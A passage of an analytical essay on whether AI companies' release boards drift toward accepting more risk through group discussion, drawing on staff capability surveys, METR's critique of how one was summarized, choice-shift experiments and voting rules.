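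When one person decides, much depends on how staff word and filter the advice. Anthropic asked 16 technical employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools around it. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who gave the more alarming answers, several of whom had said other things that seemed to conflict with those answers. It concluded that they had judged the model against a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about it on reflection, and it summarized the result as 0 of 16.

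METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that one of the five never directly answered the question, so the total should have been 15 who thought it unlikely and one unclear. METR objected that employees may feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. The form also introduced the key question as being about abilities "we don't expect to see". The most reassuring answer on the form was a chance below 50 per cent, so someone who put the chance at 1 per cent would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 49 per cent.

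Suppose a company surveys 100 employees about whether a model is likely to have a dangerous ability. Twenty think it likely and 80 think it unlikely, but a tenth of each group ticks the wrong box, so the survey shows 26 "likely" answers. If the company checks only those 26, it corrects eight mistakes and reports 18 instead of the true 20, because it never finds the two worried employees who ticked "unlikely". The result is more accurate than the unchecked 26, but all the remaining errors make the model look safer.

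In April, Anthropic surveyed 18 employees about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 per cent chance of doing so after three months of improvements. Anthropic did not contact them, but wrote that it suspected the numbers would fall if it did. It called the results consistent with the model being below that level. In *Claude Mythos The System Card* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agrees but asks why consistency was the question. Such answers might be consistent with a model above or below that level, so the relevant question is how much more likely they would be in one case than in the other.

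None of this shows that Anthropic made the wrong decision. It admitted that its case for Opus 4.6 was weaker than its case for any earlier model, and it prepared the risk report its policy requires for models above the threshold. METR agreed that the risk was very low, though it relied on other evidence, including its own tests. But someone who read only "0 of 16" would think the staff had been unanimous from the start, and that impression arose without any group discussion.

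### Small bets and rare disasters

The best support for the fourth premise is that professional judges and expert panels also influence one another, so expertise does not make people immune. But experiments on avoiding losses are evidence against it. *Why do groups cooperate more than individuals to reduce risks?* (Gong, Baron and Kunreuther, 2013) reports an experiment in which players faced a possible loss of 100 tokens and could pay 45 to make it less likely. They played with a computer that sometimes paid too. Paying cut a player's chance of the loss from 52 to 20 per cent if the computer did not pay, and from 40 per cent to zero if it did. Groups of three paid 38 per cent of the time and individuals 29 per cent, a significant difference.

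This result also counts against the first premise. Individuals usually chose not to pay, so polarization should have made groups pay even less often. If each of three members independently favoured paying 29 per cent of the time, a majority would favour it only 20 per cent of the time, but the groups moved toward caution.

The same researchers had found a larger difference in an earlier experiment with 202 people, in which groups played against groups and individuals against individuals. *Group Cooperation under Uncertainty*, by Gong, Baron and Kunreuther, reports that groups paid 52 per cent of the time and individuals 22 per cent. When a definite cost replaced the chance of a loss, the pattern reversed, and groups paid 32 per cent of the time and individuals 78 per cent. Gong and colleagues think that group members facing uncertain losses want to avoid feeling guilty or being blamed if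 things go wrong.

Members of a release body would have far more to feel guilty about than the players did, but the loss they face might also be much less likely. A player who did not pay had at least a 40 per cent chance of losing 100 tokens, worth $2 a person, and only about a fifth of the participants received their winnings. A release body may be considering a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Its members may expect never to see it happen, so the prospect of blame might restrain them less.

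Research on rarer losses mostly concerns individuals. Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, asked people what they would pay for insurance. Many would pay nothing, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. Worry explained the amounts much better than people's estimates of the probability. When the probability was ambiguous, making it 1,000 times higher had almost no effect on what people would pay.

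Some members of a release board may dismiss a rare danger while others insist on strong protection. Opposing camps tend to move closer together, so this split would not lead to a general drift toward risk. A group could also change its estimate of the danger a great deal without changing its decision.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the closest thing to a test with experts, a forecasting tournament with 170 participants. Half were specialists in long-term dangers and half were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants made their own forecasts, then discussed the questions in online groups with others of the same type and could revise their answers. They typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions, but the specialists and superforecasters still disagreed substantially. However, participants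 only estimated risks and did not have to decide whether to accept any. None of these studies shows what a group of experts does when it must accept or refuse a small chance of irreversible harm.

### Rules that might offset a shift

A shift in opinion does not always change a decision. Suppose five members rate a proposed release at 6, 6, 5, 5 and 3 on a scale from 1 (refuse) to 7 (approve). The average is 5, and four of the five would approve. If discussion moves the objector from 3 to 5, the average rises to 5.4 and all five approve. Under majority rule, they would have released the model anyway. If approval must be unanimous, the discussion has turned a refusal into a release. A unanimity rule makes a body stricter overall, but it also gives members more opportunity to change the result by persuading each other.

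The members might still become laxer under majority rule in a way the vote would not show, for example by approving the same model with fewer safeguards.

A second body with a veto can more than offset a risky shift in the first if it judges independently. Suppose each adviser alone would pass 20 per cent of unsafe models, and discussion raises the group's rate to 30 per cent. If a board committee independently passes 20 per cent, only 6 per cent of unsafe models get past both. But if the committee repeats the advisers' verdict half the time and judges independently otherwise, 18 per cent get through, almost as many as one adviser would pass alone.

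The best support for the fifth premise is therefore the lack of evidence that OpenAI's board committee, which has part-time members and no known staff, judges independently. The best objection is that the committee has delayed releases. But no rule inside one company can prevent the unilateralist's curse if several companies decide separately.

### If the members are cautious

If a company filled its release board with the worried employees Mills describes, then by the same reasoning discussion would make them more cautious, and the board would accept less risk than its members would alone. This argument differs from the original only in the second premise, about which way the members lean, so we need to know their leaning to choose between the two.

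Too much caution can also do harm. In the experiment with the computer, paying 45 tokens reduced the expected loss by only 32 or 40 tokens, so players lost an average of 13 or 5 each time they paid. The groups' greater caution therefore left them with fewer tokens on average. A release board that refuses a safe model prevents whatever good the model could do, and may send customers to a rival with weaker safeguards.

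Refusing to release a model may not be the safer choice, since the model can still do harm from inside the company, as in the Hugging Face breach. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### Riskier than its members, or too risky

Even if all five premises were true, they would not show that release boards take too much risk, because how much is too much depends on a limit set from outside the group. Suppose the members' own limits average a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a careful analysis on the public's behalf would allow only 0.1 per cent. A procedure that entirely removed the shift caused by group discussion would still let the board accept five times the risk that the analysis allows.

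The companies' public statements do not give a limit precise enough for this comparison. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Releasing the models may have been right, but nobody can tell from those words how much more risk the company accepted. Research on choice shifts also cannot establish whether the risk that remained when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra was acceptable, because that depends on how well the model's protections work and how much the public gains.

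### What would settle the question

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discussion strengthens the initial lean | Members who lean toward release favour it more in private afterwards | Their average stays the same or moves toward neutral |
| 2. Members lean toward release | Private answers before meetings usually favour release | They usually favour refusal or depend on the model |
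| 3. The group's discussion decides | Outcomes follow the group even when the executive had privately disagreed | Outcomes follow the executive's earlier view or a test score |
| 4. The findings carry over | Experts who decide about rare disasters shift as other groups do | They do not shift, or always become more cautious |
| 5. Rules do not offset the shift | Final decisions are laxer than members' private choices before discussion | Vetoes and other rules remove the difference |

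Most of this evidence would be easy to collect. Before each meeting, every member could privately write down an estimate of the chance of severe harm, the highest chance they would accept, and a vote. They could do the same afterwards, as the forecasters did with their estimates. Recording the estimate separately from the limit would show whether members had become more tolerant of risk or had only come to think the model safer. An executive who decides alone should write down a view before reading the group's advice. METR's suggestions for staff surveys would also help, especially using neutral wording and letting people give any percentage.

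Interpreting the records would take longer. If release bodies shifted and varied as much as the mostly male groups in the Kiel lottery experiment, they would need to make 100 decisions before the average shift was two standard errors from zero. A company that made ten such decisions a year would need a decade.

Researchers could get some answers sooner by randomly assigning experts to many panels, giving each panel the file on a past model, and having some panels vote without discussion. This would test the first, fourth and fifth premises, although the experts would know that their votes would not affect a real release. Only the companies' own records can show which way real board members lean and whether their discussions decide anything.
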